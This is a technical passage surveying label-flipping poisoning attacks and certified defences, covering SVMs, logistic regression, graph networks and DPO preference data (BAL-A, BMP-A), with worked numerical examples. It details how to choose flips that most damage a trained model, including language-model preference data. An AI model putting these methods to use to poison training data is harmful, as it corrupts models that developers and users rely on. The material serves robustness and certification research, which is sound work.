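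The table shows the collective results for a two-class version of the citation network Cora-ML with 20 training labels, measured as the share of test predictions that stay the same under the worst possible flips. Of the graph networks tested, the one in the middle column is the closest to a linear classifier because its activations are linear. The ordinary network ignores the links between papers.

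| Labels the attacker may flip | Linear graph network, unchanged | Ordinary network, unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.8% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 63.2% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 49.6% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 46.0% | 38.8% |
| 5 | 45.2% | 37.6% |
| 6 | 42.0% | 34.4% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 17.2% |

Three flips changed half of the linear graph network's predictions, but another three changed less than 8% more. For a standard graph network on a network of political blogs, the plateau was almost perfectly flat at 42% from three flips to six. The decline was much steadier on Citeseer, another citation network.

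Sabanayagam and colleagues do not know what causes the plateau. A few flips may be enough to push nearly all predictions into one class. About half the inputs would already be in that class and keep their predictions, and changing those too would require a different attack with more flips. The height of the plateau fits this explanation, but the researchers did not report which predictions had changed.

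### When a small C makes the SVM easy

The constant in the big-M constraint also shows when the whole problem becomes simple. If C Σ_j |K_ij| − 1 is zero or negative for every training point, no point can have a margin above 1, whatever the labels. This is the condition in Mohgaonkar and colleagues' method, ScaLabelCert, which they write as

max_i Σ_j |K_ij| ≤ 1/C

The proof uses the dual problem, in which the learner minimises over the coefficients α_i. The slope of the dual objective with respect to α_i is m_i − 1. Under the condition, this slope is never positive, so setting every coefficient to its cap C minimises the objective. The score of a test input is then C Σ y′_i K_ti, where K_ti = x_t · x_i. This has the same form as for the squared loss, with h_i = C K_ti, so sorting again finds the best flips. Sorting n labels takes on the order of n log n steps and requires no solver.

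In the six-point example, Σ_j |K_ij| is 13 times |x_i|, and its largest value is 52. The condition therefore requires C to be at most 1/52. At C = 1/52, the clean weight is 0.25 and the point at 4 has a margin of 1.

This speed requires a much simpler classifier. The sums in the condition grow with the training set, so C has to shrink. For 50,000 points of length 1 whose inner products average 0.5 in absolute value, C could be at most 0.00004. An SVM normally concentrates on the points near the boundary, but when the condition holds it gives every point the same coefficient, so the weight vector is C Σ y_i x_i. If the classes are equally large, this vector points from the average of one class to the average of the other. Mohgaonkar and colleagues acknowledge that such a small C may not give the best accuracy, but they report that accuracy stays competitive.

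The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training labels. A pretrained network turned each image into features, and the classifier on top was an infinitely wide network without a non-linear activation, which amounts to a linear classifier. ScaLabelCert could certify some of the correct predictions against as many as 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, which is far more than LabelCert can do.

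With more than two classes, the method trains one classifier per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Sorting still finds the fewest flips that change a prediction to any other class. Forcing the prediction to one particular class is harder, because the attacker has to raise that class's score above all the others at once. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe that version as NP-hard and compute upper and lower bounds instead.

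The collective problem is still hard when C is small, because the set-cover proof uses an SVM with a small C. Neither exact method can handle an SVM with an ordinary C and thousands of training labels, even when the attacker targets only one test input.

### Logistic loss: every flip is a fixed vector

For the logistic loss, flipping a label changes the loss of an example from log(1 + e^(−m)) to log(1 + e^m). Since 1 + e^m = e^m (1 + e^(−m)), the difference is

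log(1 + e^m) − log(1 + e^(−m)) = m

Flipping label i therefore adds C m_i = C y_i (w·x_i) to the training objective. This term is linear in w, so each flip shifts the gradient by the fixed vector C y_i x_i.

The squared loss has the same property, because (1 + m)² − (1 − m)² = 4m. For the hinge loss the difference is 2m, but only when the margin m is between −1 and 1. The condition in ScaLabelCert keeps every margin in that range.

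Write J(w) for the clean training objective. After the attack, w* is the trained solution exactly when

∇J(w*) + Σ z_i C y_i x_i = 0

The attacker can compute the clean gradient at w* once and then search for flips that satisfy this equation, without training a model for each candidate set of flips.

This is less useful than the formula for the squared loss if the attacker wants to change a prediction. The clean gradient is not linear in w, so the attacker can't write the trained weights as a sum of contributions and sort those contributions. The attacker has to choose w* first. Many weight vectors give the wanted prediction, but some need many more flips than others, and some can't be reached by any set of flips.

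In the six-point example with C = 1, suppose the attacker aims for w* = 0, where the classifier is about to reverse. The gradient on the clean data is −6.5 at that weight, and flipping each of the six labels would add 4, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 3 to it, respectively. The attacker cannot reach the target exactly because whole numbers cannot add up to 6.5. Flipping the labels of the points at 4 and −3 adds 7 and gives a retrained weight of about −0.05, which is close to the target and reverses every prediction.

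### Poisoning preference data

Yang and colleagues used this property in 2026 to attack preference data. They show that it holds for linear reward models, because fitting one is logistic regression on feature differences.

The analysis mainly concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The theory covers log-linear models, in which the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant for each prompt. The shift from a flip is then β, a DPO setting, times the feature difference, with its sign set by the original label. In a full neural network the shift also depends on the current weights, so the equation above describes only one set of weights, and training may end at a different one.

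Two of their results hold for any method of choosing flips:

- If the flips leave a gradient of length ε at the target, the trained weights lie within ε/μ of it, where μ measures how strongly the objective curves. A near miss in the sum of vectors therefore produces a model close to the target.
- If no answer's feature vector is longer than 1, each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. An attacker who wants to hit the target exactly needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips, where g is the clean gradient at the target.

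They also give conditions under which no attack within a budget of B flips can reach the target. One condition is that ‖g‖ − ε exceeds √B times the largest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the flip vectors. Such a condition rules out reaching only a single target model, so the same budget could still do harm in some other way.

Yang and colleagues propose two algorithms for finding the flips. The binary-aware lattice attack (BAL-A) first lets the attacker use each flip vector any whole number of times, which turns the search into the well-studied problem of finding the lattice point closest to a target. It then adds a penalty, P² times the sum of the squares of these whole numbers, to discourage using any vector more than once and to keep the number of flips low. Standard lattice algorithms find an approximate solution, and BAL-A rounds any of the numbers outside the range from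 0 to 1.

BAL-A has two guarantees, one requiring a large P and the other a small P. If P is above one threshold, the best solution uses no vector more than once in either direction. If it is below another, the best choice of flips is the smallest set that hits the target exactly. Yang and colleagues prove that no single P works for every dataset. In their experiment on artificial data, the first guarantee required P to be at least 1.69 and the second required it to be below about 0.68, so no value satisfied both. On real preferences, the thresholds were 6.72 and 1.32. Both guarantees also apply to the best solution, which the lattice algorithms only approximate. For 50 labels, the worst-case bound allows their answer to be more than 200 million times as far from the target as the closest lattice point.

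BAL-A did much better than that in practice. Yang and colleagues took comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and used a small language model to turn the text into 768 features. They chose seven of 50 comparisons at random, calculated the gradient target that flipping those seven would hit exactly, and gave it to BAL-A. The algorithm found the seven flips almost every time when P was below 1.32, but soon began to miss them as P increased further.

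The other algorithm, the binary matching pursuit attack (BMP-A), is greedy. At each step it picks the flip vector whose direction best matches what remains of the target, subtracts that vector, and continues until the remainder is small or the budget runs out. It provably finds the right flips if no two flip vectors point in similar directions. On artificial data with 200 labels, this guarantee covered only three flips, although BMP-A still found most of the flips in somewhat larger attacks.

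Yang and colleagues tested BMP-A on 401 real comparisons with ten planted flips. It did worse on a random sample, in which some flip vectors were very similar, than on comparisons selected to have dissimilar vectors. Part of the problem may be that its selection rule ignores whether a vector points towards the remainder or directly away from it. Subtracting one that points away makes the remainder larger. However, BMP-A is much faster than BAL-A. In one test with 50 comparisons, both algorithms found all seven flips, BAL-A in 0.69 seconds and BMP-A in about 0.00014 seconds.

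These experiments confirm that the algorithms can recover a planted attack, but all of them used at least as many features as labels. In that case, as long as the flip vectors are linearly independent, the equation for the target has only one solution, which ordinary linear algebra finds without search. The problem is hard when there are more labels than features, as in the 20,000 comparisons from which Yang and colleagues drew their samples.

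The effect on the trained model is also less clear than the recovery rates. Training on the recovered flips gave a model close to the one trained on the planted flips, but the distance between them hardly changed when BAL-A missed most of the planted flips. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small training sets, in which different flips can lead to similar models. However, in the test where both algorithms found all seven flips, the distance between the attacked model and the one trained on clean labels was about 19 times the distance between the models trained on the recovered and planted flips.

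## How do relaxation and search methods find good flips for support vector machines?

For an SVM with an ordinary C and thousands of training labels, an attacker can only approximate the best set of flips. Some methods published between 2011 and 2023 replace the attacker's objective with one that is easier to optimise, while others search through sets of flips and retrain the classifier to test them.

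### ALFA: replacing the attacker's objective

In the bilevel program, the attacker maximizes the retrained classifier's loss while the learner minimizes it. The Adversarial Label Flips Attack (ALFA), which Xiao, Xiao and Eckert published in 2012, avoids this conflict by searching for labels that the clean classifier fits badly and the retrained classifier fits well. A classifier that fits such labels must differ a lot from the clean one, so it will probably do badly on the original labels.

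Write J_z(w) for the training objective on the flipped labels, ŵ for the clean weights and w_z for the weights after retraining. ALFA chooses z to minimise

J_z(w_z) − J_z(ŵ)

Retraining minimises J_z, so this difference is never positive. The attacker wants it as far below zero as possible.

To optimise over labels, ALFA lists every training point twice, once with its original label and once with the opposite one. A selection variable q_i for each of the 2n entries equals 1 if the entry is in the training set and 0 if not. Exactly one copy of each point must be in, so q_i + q_{i+n} = 1, and the total cost of the flipped copies must stay within the budget. The problem becomes

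minimise over q and w: C · Σ q_i [L(y_i, f(x_i)) − L(y_i, f̂(x_i))] + ½||w||²

where the sum runs over all 2n entries and f̂ is the clean classifier. The labels in this formula are fixed, and only the weights q_i on the losses vary. The losses of f̂ are constants that the attacker computes once.

ALFA then relaxes the problem by letting each q_i take any value between 0 and 1, and alternates between two steps:

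- With the classifier fixed, the objective is linear in q, so a linear program finds the best labels.
- With q fixed, the clean losses drop out and what remains is SVM training with a weight on each loss. This is a quadratic program.

When the values stop changing, ALFA flips the labels whose flipped copies have the largest q, up to the budget. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert report that convergence usually took 5 to 10 rounds.

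Flipping a label lowers the linear program's objective by C times a gain, which is the amount the flip raises the clean classifier's loss on that point plus the amount it lowers the current classifier's loss on it. If every flip uses the same amount of the budget and the budget allows a whole number of flips, B, the best choice is the B flips with the largest gains, leaving out any with negative gains. Sorting finds them, and every q_i comes out as 0 or 1 (except possibly in a tie), so the final rounding changes nothing. If flips use different amounts of the budget, at most one point ends up partly flipped, so the relaxation weakens the attack very little in either case.

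ALFA begins by setting all the new classifier's losses to zero, so the first round uses only the clean classifier's part of the gain. This part grows with the clean margin, so the first round flips the points furthest from the boundary on their correct side. In the six-point example with C = 1 and a budget of two, these are the points at 4 and −3. Retraining changes the weight from 1 to −0.25, and the next round has these gains:

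| Training point | Rise in the clean classifier's loss | Fall in the new classifier's loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| −2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| −3 | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

The same two points still have the largest gains, so ALFA stops after one retraining with the best possible pair.

### What ALFA gives up

ALFA leaves the learner's problem unchanged, since the quadratic program is ordinary training on the chosen labels, but it changes the attacker's objective. The attacker wants the retrained classifier to have a high loss on the original labels, yet ALFA's objective omits that loss for flipped points. ALFA instead maximises J_z(ŵ) − J_z(w_z), which measures how much worse the clean classifier ŵ fits the flipped data than the retrained classifier w_z does.

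For some learners this makes no difference. Under the squared loss, labels do not affect the curvature of the training objective, so the shortfall of the clean classifier on the flipped labels equals the shortfall of the retrained classifier on the original ones. Minimising ALFA's objective is then the same as maximising the loss plus regulariser on the original labels, the objective that Xiao, Biggio and colleagues later adopted. The two objectives are also equivalent for an SVM whose C is so small that every coefficient equals C. The shortfall is then ½||w_z − ŵ||², half the squared distance the weights moved.

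For an ordinary SVM, ALFA's objective can rank flips differently from the loss plus regulariser on the original labels. In the six-point example, flipping the labels of points 2 and −2 reduces the weight to 1/3 and gives a loss plus regulariser of 2.06 on the original labels. Flipping −3 and 1 reduces the weight only to 1/2 and gives 1.13. ALFA's objective still ranks the second pair higher, with a shortfall of 1.88 against 1.78 for the first.

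Measuring movement can also give a harmful flip and a harmless one the same value. In the four-point example with C = 0.05, points r and s have the same features and opposite labels, so flipping either one moves the weights equally far, in opposite directions. ALFA's objective therefore scores both flips equally, even though flipping r causes four errors, while flipping s causes none and makes the classifier more confident. ALFA's starting rule leads it to flip r, because the clean classifier gets s wrong, but a search that began with s flipped would keep that flip.

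Xiao, Xiao and Eckert guarantee only that the objective never rises. Each step minimises it over one set of variables with the other fixed, so the alternation may stop at a point where only changing the labels and classifier together would lower the objective further. Such points are to be expected because, once the classifier has adapted to q, the objective is a concave function of q, and a concave function can have local minima at many corners of the allowed region.

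Even the global minimum may not be the most damaging attack. In the four-point example with a budget of two, the minimum is to flip r and either p or q, but flipping both p and q does more damage.

### FALFA: the same objective with cross-entropy

Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, applied ALFA's objective to classifiers trained with cross-entropy, which for two classes is the logistic loss. Their method, FALFA, writes the labels as 0 and 1. The part of the objective that depends on the labels is then a sum over the training points of

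y′_i (f̂(x_i) − f(x_i))

where the scores are log-odds. For a fixed classifier this is linear in the labels, so FALFA can choose them with a linear program and needs no second copy of the data.

Flipping a label raises the logistic loss by the margin m, so in that program the gain from a flip is the point's margin under the clean classifier minus its margin under the current one. FALFA therefore flips the labels of the points whose margins have fallen most. Before any retraining, the two classifiers are identical and every gain is zero, so FALFA starts from a random set of flips, retrains, and then alternates between choosing labels and retraining. Its result can depend on the random start.

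The budget limits Σ |y′_i − y_i|, which is not linear. Chang and colleagues replace each absolute value with λ_i(y′_i − y_i), where λ_i = 1 if the original label is 0 and λ_i = −1 if it is 1. The two expressions are equal because a label of 0 can only go up and a label of 1 can only go down. Their printed algorithm reverses the signs of λ. Taken literally, that would make the left side of the constraint negative for every set of flips, so the budget would not limit the attacker.

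Chang and colleagues attribute much of FALFA's speed to its smaller linear program. They estimate that the time to solve one grows as about n^2.5, so halving the number of variables would make each round about 5.6 times faster. They also found that FALFA needed two rounds on average, against more than five for ALFA. The saving per round doesn't depend on cross-entropy, though, because Xiao, Biggio and colleagues had already rewritten ALFA with one variable per point. When every flip counts equally toward the attack budget, sorting can replace the linear program in both methods. The total times are also hard to compare, because FALFA attacked a neural network while ALFA attacked an SVM with an RBF kernel. FALFA took 22 seconds and ALFA 406 on the dataset where FALFA was slowest, and they took 5.3 and 7.4 seconds on the dataset where the difference was smallest.

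Chang and colleagues tested FALFA on networks with two hidden layers, but it works with any classifier trained on cross-entropy, including logistic regression. It does not cover the standard SVM, because a flip does not always change the hinge loss in proportion to the margin. If logistic regression is trained to its optimum and the objective includes the regulariser, each round lowers the objective, as in ALFA. This is not guaranteed for a neural network trained by stochastic gradient descent, because training may stop short of the optimum.

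### ALFA-tilt: many candidate sets, one angle

Another approach is to generate many sets of flips by a cheap rule, retrain on each set and keep the best. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov introduced one such method in 2011, and Xiao, Biggio and colleagues revised it in 2015 under the name ALFA-tilt. It gives every training point a score

v_i = α_i/C − β₁ s_i − β₂ t_i

and flips the B labels with the lowest scores. Here α_i is the point's coefficient in the clean SVM, s_i is its margin under that SVM, and t_i is its margin under a randomly drawn hyperplane. The method divides each kind of margin by its largest value, and both β₁ and β₂ are normally 0.1.

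The first term matters most, because α_i/C runs from 0 to 1 while each of the others can lower a score by at most 0.1. Points with α_i = 0 therefore usually come first. Among these, the margin s_i favours the points that the SVM classifies most confidently, which are likely to become support vectors once flipped.

The score favours points that the random hyperplane classifies correctly, so their flipped labels all contradict it. These flips tend to pull the boundary in a common direction, whereas flips chosen only for confidence might partly cancel one another. ALFA-tilt trains an SVM on the flipped labels, measures how far the boundary has turned, and starts again with a new hyperplane. After a set number of trials, it keeps the flips that produced the largest turn. Each trial requires training only one SVM, however many labels the attacker flips.

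The random hyperplanes in ALFA-tilt may not vary much. The method draws a random coefficient for each training point and multiplies it by the point's true label. If the coefficients are all positive, as in a real SVM, the hyperplane's normal vector points on average from one class towards the other, and with many training points each hyperplane's normal stays close to this direction. The attacks could still be strong, since the flips would then work against the direction that separates the classes.

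The 2011 version kept the set with the highest test error. The revision instead compares sets by the angle between the clean and the retrained hyperplane, assuming that the data are spread uniformly in feature space. If the data are distributed the same way in every direction and the classifier has no offset, rotating the hyperplane by 45 degrees changes a quarter of the predictions. The attacker can compute the angle from the kernel matrix, without test data.

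The formula in the 2015 paper maximises the cosine between the two weight vectors, which is almost certainly a misprint. The cosine is largest when the hyperplane has not turned at all, but the surrounding text says the attack should turn it as far as possible. Demontis, Biggio and colleagues, in *Infinity-norm Support Vector Machines against Adversarial Label Contamination* (2017), describe ALFA-tilt as maximising the angle. On that reading, it has nearly the same goal as the availability attack of Zhao and colleagues, because minimising the cosine with ŵ is the same as maximising the cosine with −ŵ. The main difference is that ALFA-tilt leaves the offset out of the angle.

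### Greedy retraining

The attack by Paudice and colleagues (2018) keeps the attacker's objective, the loss on a validation set, but simplifies the search. It tries flipping each training label in turn, retrains the linear classifier each time, and measures the validation loss. It keeps the flip that raises the loss most, then repeats the process for the next flip.

With m training points and p flips, the number of trainings is

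m + (m − 1) + … + (m − p + 1) = pm − p(p − 1)/2

or roughly p·m when p is small compared with m. Paudice and colleagues used 100 training points, so flipping 20 of them takes 1,810 trainings. On all 13,007 images in their handwritten-digits dataset, flipping a fifth of the labels would take about 30 million.

BMP-A, the greedy algorithm of Yang and colleagues for preference data, avoids repeated retraining because each flip in that setting shifts the gradient by a fixed vector. An ordinary SVM has no such shortcut because a flip's effect on its gradient depends on the current weights. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) used BMP-A to choose 48,000 flips, for which greedy retraining would need more than a billion trainings. The attack also tried targets partway to a full reversal of the model, in case the budget was too small to reach one.

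Greedy search can also miss flips that are harmful only in combination. It finds the best set when the flips' effects add up, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues proved for an SVM with a small C and one test input. With an ordinary C, it can fail even on the six-point example. At C = 1, every single flip reduces the weight from 1 to 1/2. The weight stops there because the points at 2 and −2 reach margin 1, and whichever of them still have their original labels keep it from falling further. All six flips therefore tie on any validation set. If the attacker starts with 4 or −3, the next step finds the other one and reverses every prediction. If the attacker starts with any of the other four points, a second flip can't bring the weight below 1/4, so it causes no errors.

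Related research examines which training points to remove from a regression to change its result most. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an example with five points, three of which must be removed. Greedy search first removes the point with the largest individual effect. The best set consists of three other points, whose removal makes the fitted line flat, and greedy search can't reach this set because it never puts a point back.

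Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, identify two reasons why individual effects mislead. The first, which they call amplification, occurs when similar points mask one another, so that removing them all has much more effect than the separate removals suggest. It is strongest for points with high leverage, meaning that a point's own label largely determines its fitted value. By their formula, if two identical points each have a leverage of 0.4, removing both changes the fit six times as much as removing one. The second is cancellation, where removing two points has less effect than removing one of them. Hu and colleagues found that recomputing the effects after every removal only partly helps. Greedy retraining already does this for flips, so it accounts for the flips already made but not for those still to come.

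These results apply to label flipping only by analogy, because removing a point takes its features out of the regression and so changes the effect of all the other points, whereas flipping its label leaves the features in place. Flips therefore do not interact in this way.

### Correlated clusters

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues proposed a search that depends less on its first choice. It keeps a population of candidate sets of flips, called clusters, and begins with randomly chosen single flips. For each cluster, it tests a random selection of mutations, each of which adds or undoes one flip. To test a mutation, the search retrains the SVM and counts its errors on the training set with the original labels.

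In each round, the search takes the mutation that causes the most errors of all those tested so far and adds the mutated set to the population as a new cluster. If this set exceeds the budget, the search undoes the least useful flip. It then tests mutations of the new cluster and discards the worst cluster in the population to keep the number of clusters constant. At the end, it returns the best set found in any round.

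This search is more likely than greedy retraining to find two flips that are weak separately but effective together. One of them may be among the random starting points, and the search can later drop a flip that has stopped being useful. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues use "correlated" loosely to describe flips that work well together; the search does not compute any correlation.

The search still isn't guaranteed to find the best set of flips, and an error count provides less information than a loss would. In the six-point example, the count doesn't distinguish one cluster from another until the search happens to test the pair 4 and −3. Real classes usually overlap, so a few extra flips are more likely to change the count.

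The search requires more trainings than ALFA but fewer than greedy retraining. It tests each label as a mutation with probability B/n, so each new cluster takes about B trainings, and it runs for at least B rounds. For 100 flips among 500 points, that is at least 10,000 trainings, compared with about 45,000 for greedy retraining and perhaps ten for ALFA. ALFA-CR, the other new method in the 2015 paper, uses gradients instead of trial and error.

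## How do gradient methods choose flips, and what do they approximate?

Greedy retraining and correlated clusters measure the effect of a flip by making it and retraining the classifier. A gradient method calculates how the trained classifier would respond to a slight change in each label, adjusts all the labels together, and retrains once per step. This requires the derivative of the trained weights w with respect to each label.

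### How trained weights respond to a label

A real label is either flipped or not, so the derivative requires a definition of a partly flipped label. One option, which ALFA uses, is to let z_i take values between 0 and 1 and give point i a mixture of two losses:

(1 − z_i) L(y_i, f(x_i)) + z_i L(−y_i, f(x_i))

After training, the gradient of the training objective is zero. A small rise in z_i makes it non-zero, and w has to move until it is zero again. For the logistic loss this gives

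∂w/∂z_i = −H⁻¹ C y_i x_i

where C y_i x_i is the fixed vector by which a flip shifts the gradient, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. The more steeply the objective curves, the less w moves.

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) differentiates an SVM's solution in a similar way to choose where an attacker should place new training points. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) applies the idea to logistic and linear regression as well. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) explains that the method suits learners with a convex objective because a zero gradient then guarantees a global minimum. *Hard to Forget* (2021), which attacks models that must delete training data on request,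 uses the same kind of formula to avoid differentiating through every step of the training algorithm.

For the squared loss, the derivative predicts the effect of a full flip exactly, because w is linear in the labels. For other losses, the prediction can be far off. In the six-point example, logistic regression with C = 1 and no offset gives w = 1.08. The derivative predicts that flipping the label of the point at 4 will lower w by 1.51, to −0.43, which would reverse every prediction. Retraining gives w = 0.27, which reverses none. The objective's curvature H rises from 2.65 at w = 1.08 to 9.75 at w = 0, so w moves less and less as it falls.

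An attacker can limit this error by recalculating the estimates after each flip. The attack on image classifiers in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) flips the label with the largest estimated effect on a test input, recalculates, and continues until the prediction changes. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) ranks all the labels once by their estimated effect on a predicted probability and flips them in that order.

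### ALFA-CR: differentiating the SVM's conditions

ALFA-CR (continuous relaxation), the gradient method in the 2015 paper by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, lets each label y′_i take any real value in a range. It trains the SVM on these values with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y′_i f(x_i)). The attacker's objective is the regulariser plus the loss on the original labels.

The derivative comes from the KKT conditions. ALFA-CR assumes that a very small change in a label leaves every point in its current group, whether reserve (α_i = 0), margin (0 < α_i < C) or error (α_i = C). Only the offset b and the coefficients of the margin points can then change.

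Let r_j be the rate at which α_j changes as label k changes, and r_b the rate for b. Every margin point s must stay at margin 1, which requires

Σ y′_s y′_j K_sj r_j + y′_s r_b = −α_k y′_s K_sk

with an extra term −f(x_k) on the right if s = k. The condition Σ α_i y′_i = 0 must also continue to hold, so

Σ y′_j r_j = −α_k

Both sums run over the margin points. The equations form a linear system with one unknown for each margin point and one for the offset. Solving it gives the change in every score, and from that the change in the attacker's objective.

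If k is a reserve point, the right-hand sides are all zero and so is the solution. The trained SVM is the same whether such a point's label is 1 or 0.99. ALFA-CR's gradient is therefore zero for the labels of the points that the SVM classifies most safely, although flipping those can do the most damage. Under the mixture of losses, even a slightly flipped reserve point would affect w, because its flipped copy has a large hinge loss. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes the same difficulty for attacks that move an added point, which stop making progress if that point becomes a reserve point.

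The search starts at the clean labels, where the attacker's objective equals the learner's training objective, which the clean SVM has already minimised. With a smooth loss, the gradient there would be zero and the search could not begin. The hinge loss has a kink at margin 1, and ALFA-CR treats its slope there as zero, so points on the margin usually make the overall gradient non-zero.

Even that gradient can be misleading, because lowering a label from 1 to 0.8 raises the score needed for zero hinge loss from 1 to 1/0.8 = 1.25. Suppose an SVM with C = 2 and no offset has training points at 4, 1 and −3, each labelled with its sign. The clean weight is 1, and only the point at 1 is a support vector. Lowering that point's label to 0.8 raises the weight to 1.25, whereas fully flipping it lowers the weight to 1/3. The objective treats the larger weight as damage, so ALFA-CR lowers this label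 and leaves the other two unchanged. With a budget of one and small steps, it ends up flipping the point at 1, which is the least harmful of the three possible flips. Flipping the point at 4 would reduce the weight to 0.

After each step, ALFA-CR clips the labels to the allowed range and retrains, because points move between groups when the labels change by more than a tiny amount. Training can start from the previous coefficients to save time. With N planned steps and a budget of B flips, the method adds one hard flip about every N/B steps. Each time, it takes the best real-valued labels found so far and ranks the points by how far these labels have moved from the originals. It flips the top point the first time, the top two the second time, and so on, then continues from the hard labels. It returns the last set of hard labels without checking that this set does more harm than earlier ones.

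Even so, ALFA-CR worked reasonably well on small artificial datasets. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues flipped 20 labels among 200 training points that a straight line could separate. ALFA-CR raised a linear SVM's test error from 2.25% to 8%, compared with 4.9% for ALFA, 5.5% for the best of ten random sets and 10% for correlated clusters. The reserve points are probably less of an obstacle when the classes lie close together, because each hard flip moves the boundary and brings new points into the calculation.

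### Projected gradient ascent

Zhao and colleagues (2017) wanted a method that covered several learners. Their projected gradient ascent (PGA) maximises the cosine between w and the attacker's target w*, which they call U. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random z_i between 0 and 1 for each label, flip the labels with the largest values, and train the classifier.
2. Estimate the gradient of U with respect to every z_i, and add a small multiple of it to z.
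3. Project z back into the allowed region by cutting off values below 0 or above 1 and then reducing the values until their sum is at most B.
4. Flip the B labels with the largest z_i, starting from the original labels, and retrain.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the process converges or reaches a limit.

PGA always trains the classifier on hard labels and uses the z_i only to rank the points, so it avoids ALFA-CR's problem with labels such as 0.8. The stopping test in the printed version of step 4 mistakenly adds up values of z instead of counting flips. This running total can never exceed B after the projection, so the loop would flip every label. Zhao and colleagues presumably used the rule given above. The projection can lose part of the ranking, because values of 1.5 and 1.1 both become 1 before the reduction, but this should matter little with small steps.

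The gradient in step 2 comes from the chain rule:

∂U/∂z_i = d · (∂w/∂y′_i) · (−2y_i)

The last factor is the derivative of y′_i = y_i(1 − 2z_i). The vector d is the derivative of the cosine with respect to w. If u and u* are w and w* scaled to length 1, then

d = (u* − U u) / ||w||

This vector is perpendicular to w and points towards the target. In an availability attack the target is −ŵ, the reverse of the clean classifier, so at the clean labels u* = −u, U = −1 and d = 0. An attack that started at the clean labels would therefore never leave them, so it needs a random start.

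The middle factor is the difficult one, and here PGA takes a shortcut. The dual form of the classifier is w = Σ α_j y′_j x_j. Differentiating it properly gives

∂w/∂y′_i = α_i x_i + Σ (∂α_j/∂y′_i) y′_j x_j

with the sum over all training points. Zhao and colleagues keep only α_i x_i. This treats the coefficients as fixed, when in fact the learner recalculates every one of them after a label changes. ALFA-CR solves its linear system to find exactly the terms that PGA leaves out.

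### When the shortcut changes the ranking

The shortcut is exact for an SVM with a very small C, because every coefficient α_i stays at C. In most other cases, α_i depends on how well the classifier fits the point. In logistic regression, α_i = C/(1 + e^(m_i)), which is close to zero when the margin m_i is large. Flipping the label of such a point raises α_i almost to C, and the shortcut leaves out this increase.

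The table shows the effect on the six-point example with logistic regression, C = 1 and no offset. The points at −2 and −1 have the same values as those at 2 and 1.

| Flipped point | Change in w predicted with the Hessian | Change predicted with α fixed | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.51 | −0.10 | −0.81 |
| −3 | −1.13 | −0.22 | −0.68 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −0.41 | −0.52 |
| 1 | −0.38 | −0.51 | −0.31 |

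The Hessian overstates the effects but ranks the points correctly. With α fixed, the ranking is exactly backwards.

With the squared loss, the shortcut can even get the direction wrong, because the coefficient (1 − m_i)/λ can be negative. For example, suppose a least-squares classifier with λ = 1 and no offset is trained on three points, (3, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), all labelled +1. The attacker's target is w* = (−1, 1), and the clean classifier's cosine with w* is 0.16.

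| Flipped point | Correct derivative of the cosine | Derivative with α fixed | Cosine after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.70 | −0.70 | 0.91 |
| (1, 0) | 0.23 | 1.64 | 0.42 |
| (0, 1) | −0.94 | −0.94 | −0.99 |

The best flip is (3, 0), but its margin is 12/11, which is above 1, so PGA's estimate has the wrong sign. Retraining corrects the error in this case. If every z_i starts at 0 and the steps are small, PGA first flips (1, 0). This reduces the margin of (3, 0) to 6/11 and makes the coefficient of (3, 0) positive. Three steps later, PGA switches to flipping (3, 0).

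Zhao and colleagues could have avoided the shortcut for this loss. They give the linear system that determines the least-squares coefficients, and differentiating its solution would have given the exact effect of each flip. For logistic regression, the Hessian would have provided the missing terms, but each step would have required solving one more linear system.

Retraining may not be enough against an ordinary SVM, because every point with α_i = 0 has an estimated gradient of zero. Its z_i stays at its random starting value, apart from any reduction in the projection. PGA will flip such a point only if it started with a high value or if other flips turn it into a support vector. The result therefore depends on the random start, and Zhao and colleagues report the best of 50 runs for each attack. With thousands of training points, 50 starts cover very few of the possible sets of flips. PGA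 also returns its final labels, which may not be the best it found.

PGA found effective attacks despite these faults. In one demonstration with 100 artificial points and an arbitrary target boundary, 20 flips brought each of five models very close to the target. On larger datasets, PGA lowered an SVM's accuracy much more than ALFA did. Retraining after every step probably explains much of this, since PGA always calculates its next step from a correctly trained classifier.

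### Extending the method to kernels

PGA needs w to be a finite-dimensional vector. It is for a polynomial kernel but not for an RBF kernel, so Zhao and colleagues approximate the RBF kernel with random Fourier features. They draw q random vectors ω from the kernel's Fourier transform and replace each input x with the 2q numbers sin(ω·x) and cos(ω·x). The inner product of two such lists, divided by q, approximates the kernel's value more closely as q grows.

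The kernel SVM thus becomes a linear SVM with 2q features, and PGA runs as before. The attack then approximates both the kernel and the gradient. ALFA-CR does not need to approximate the kernel, because its equations use only kernel values.

### Choosing new flips during training

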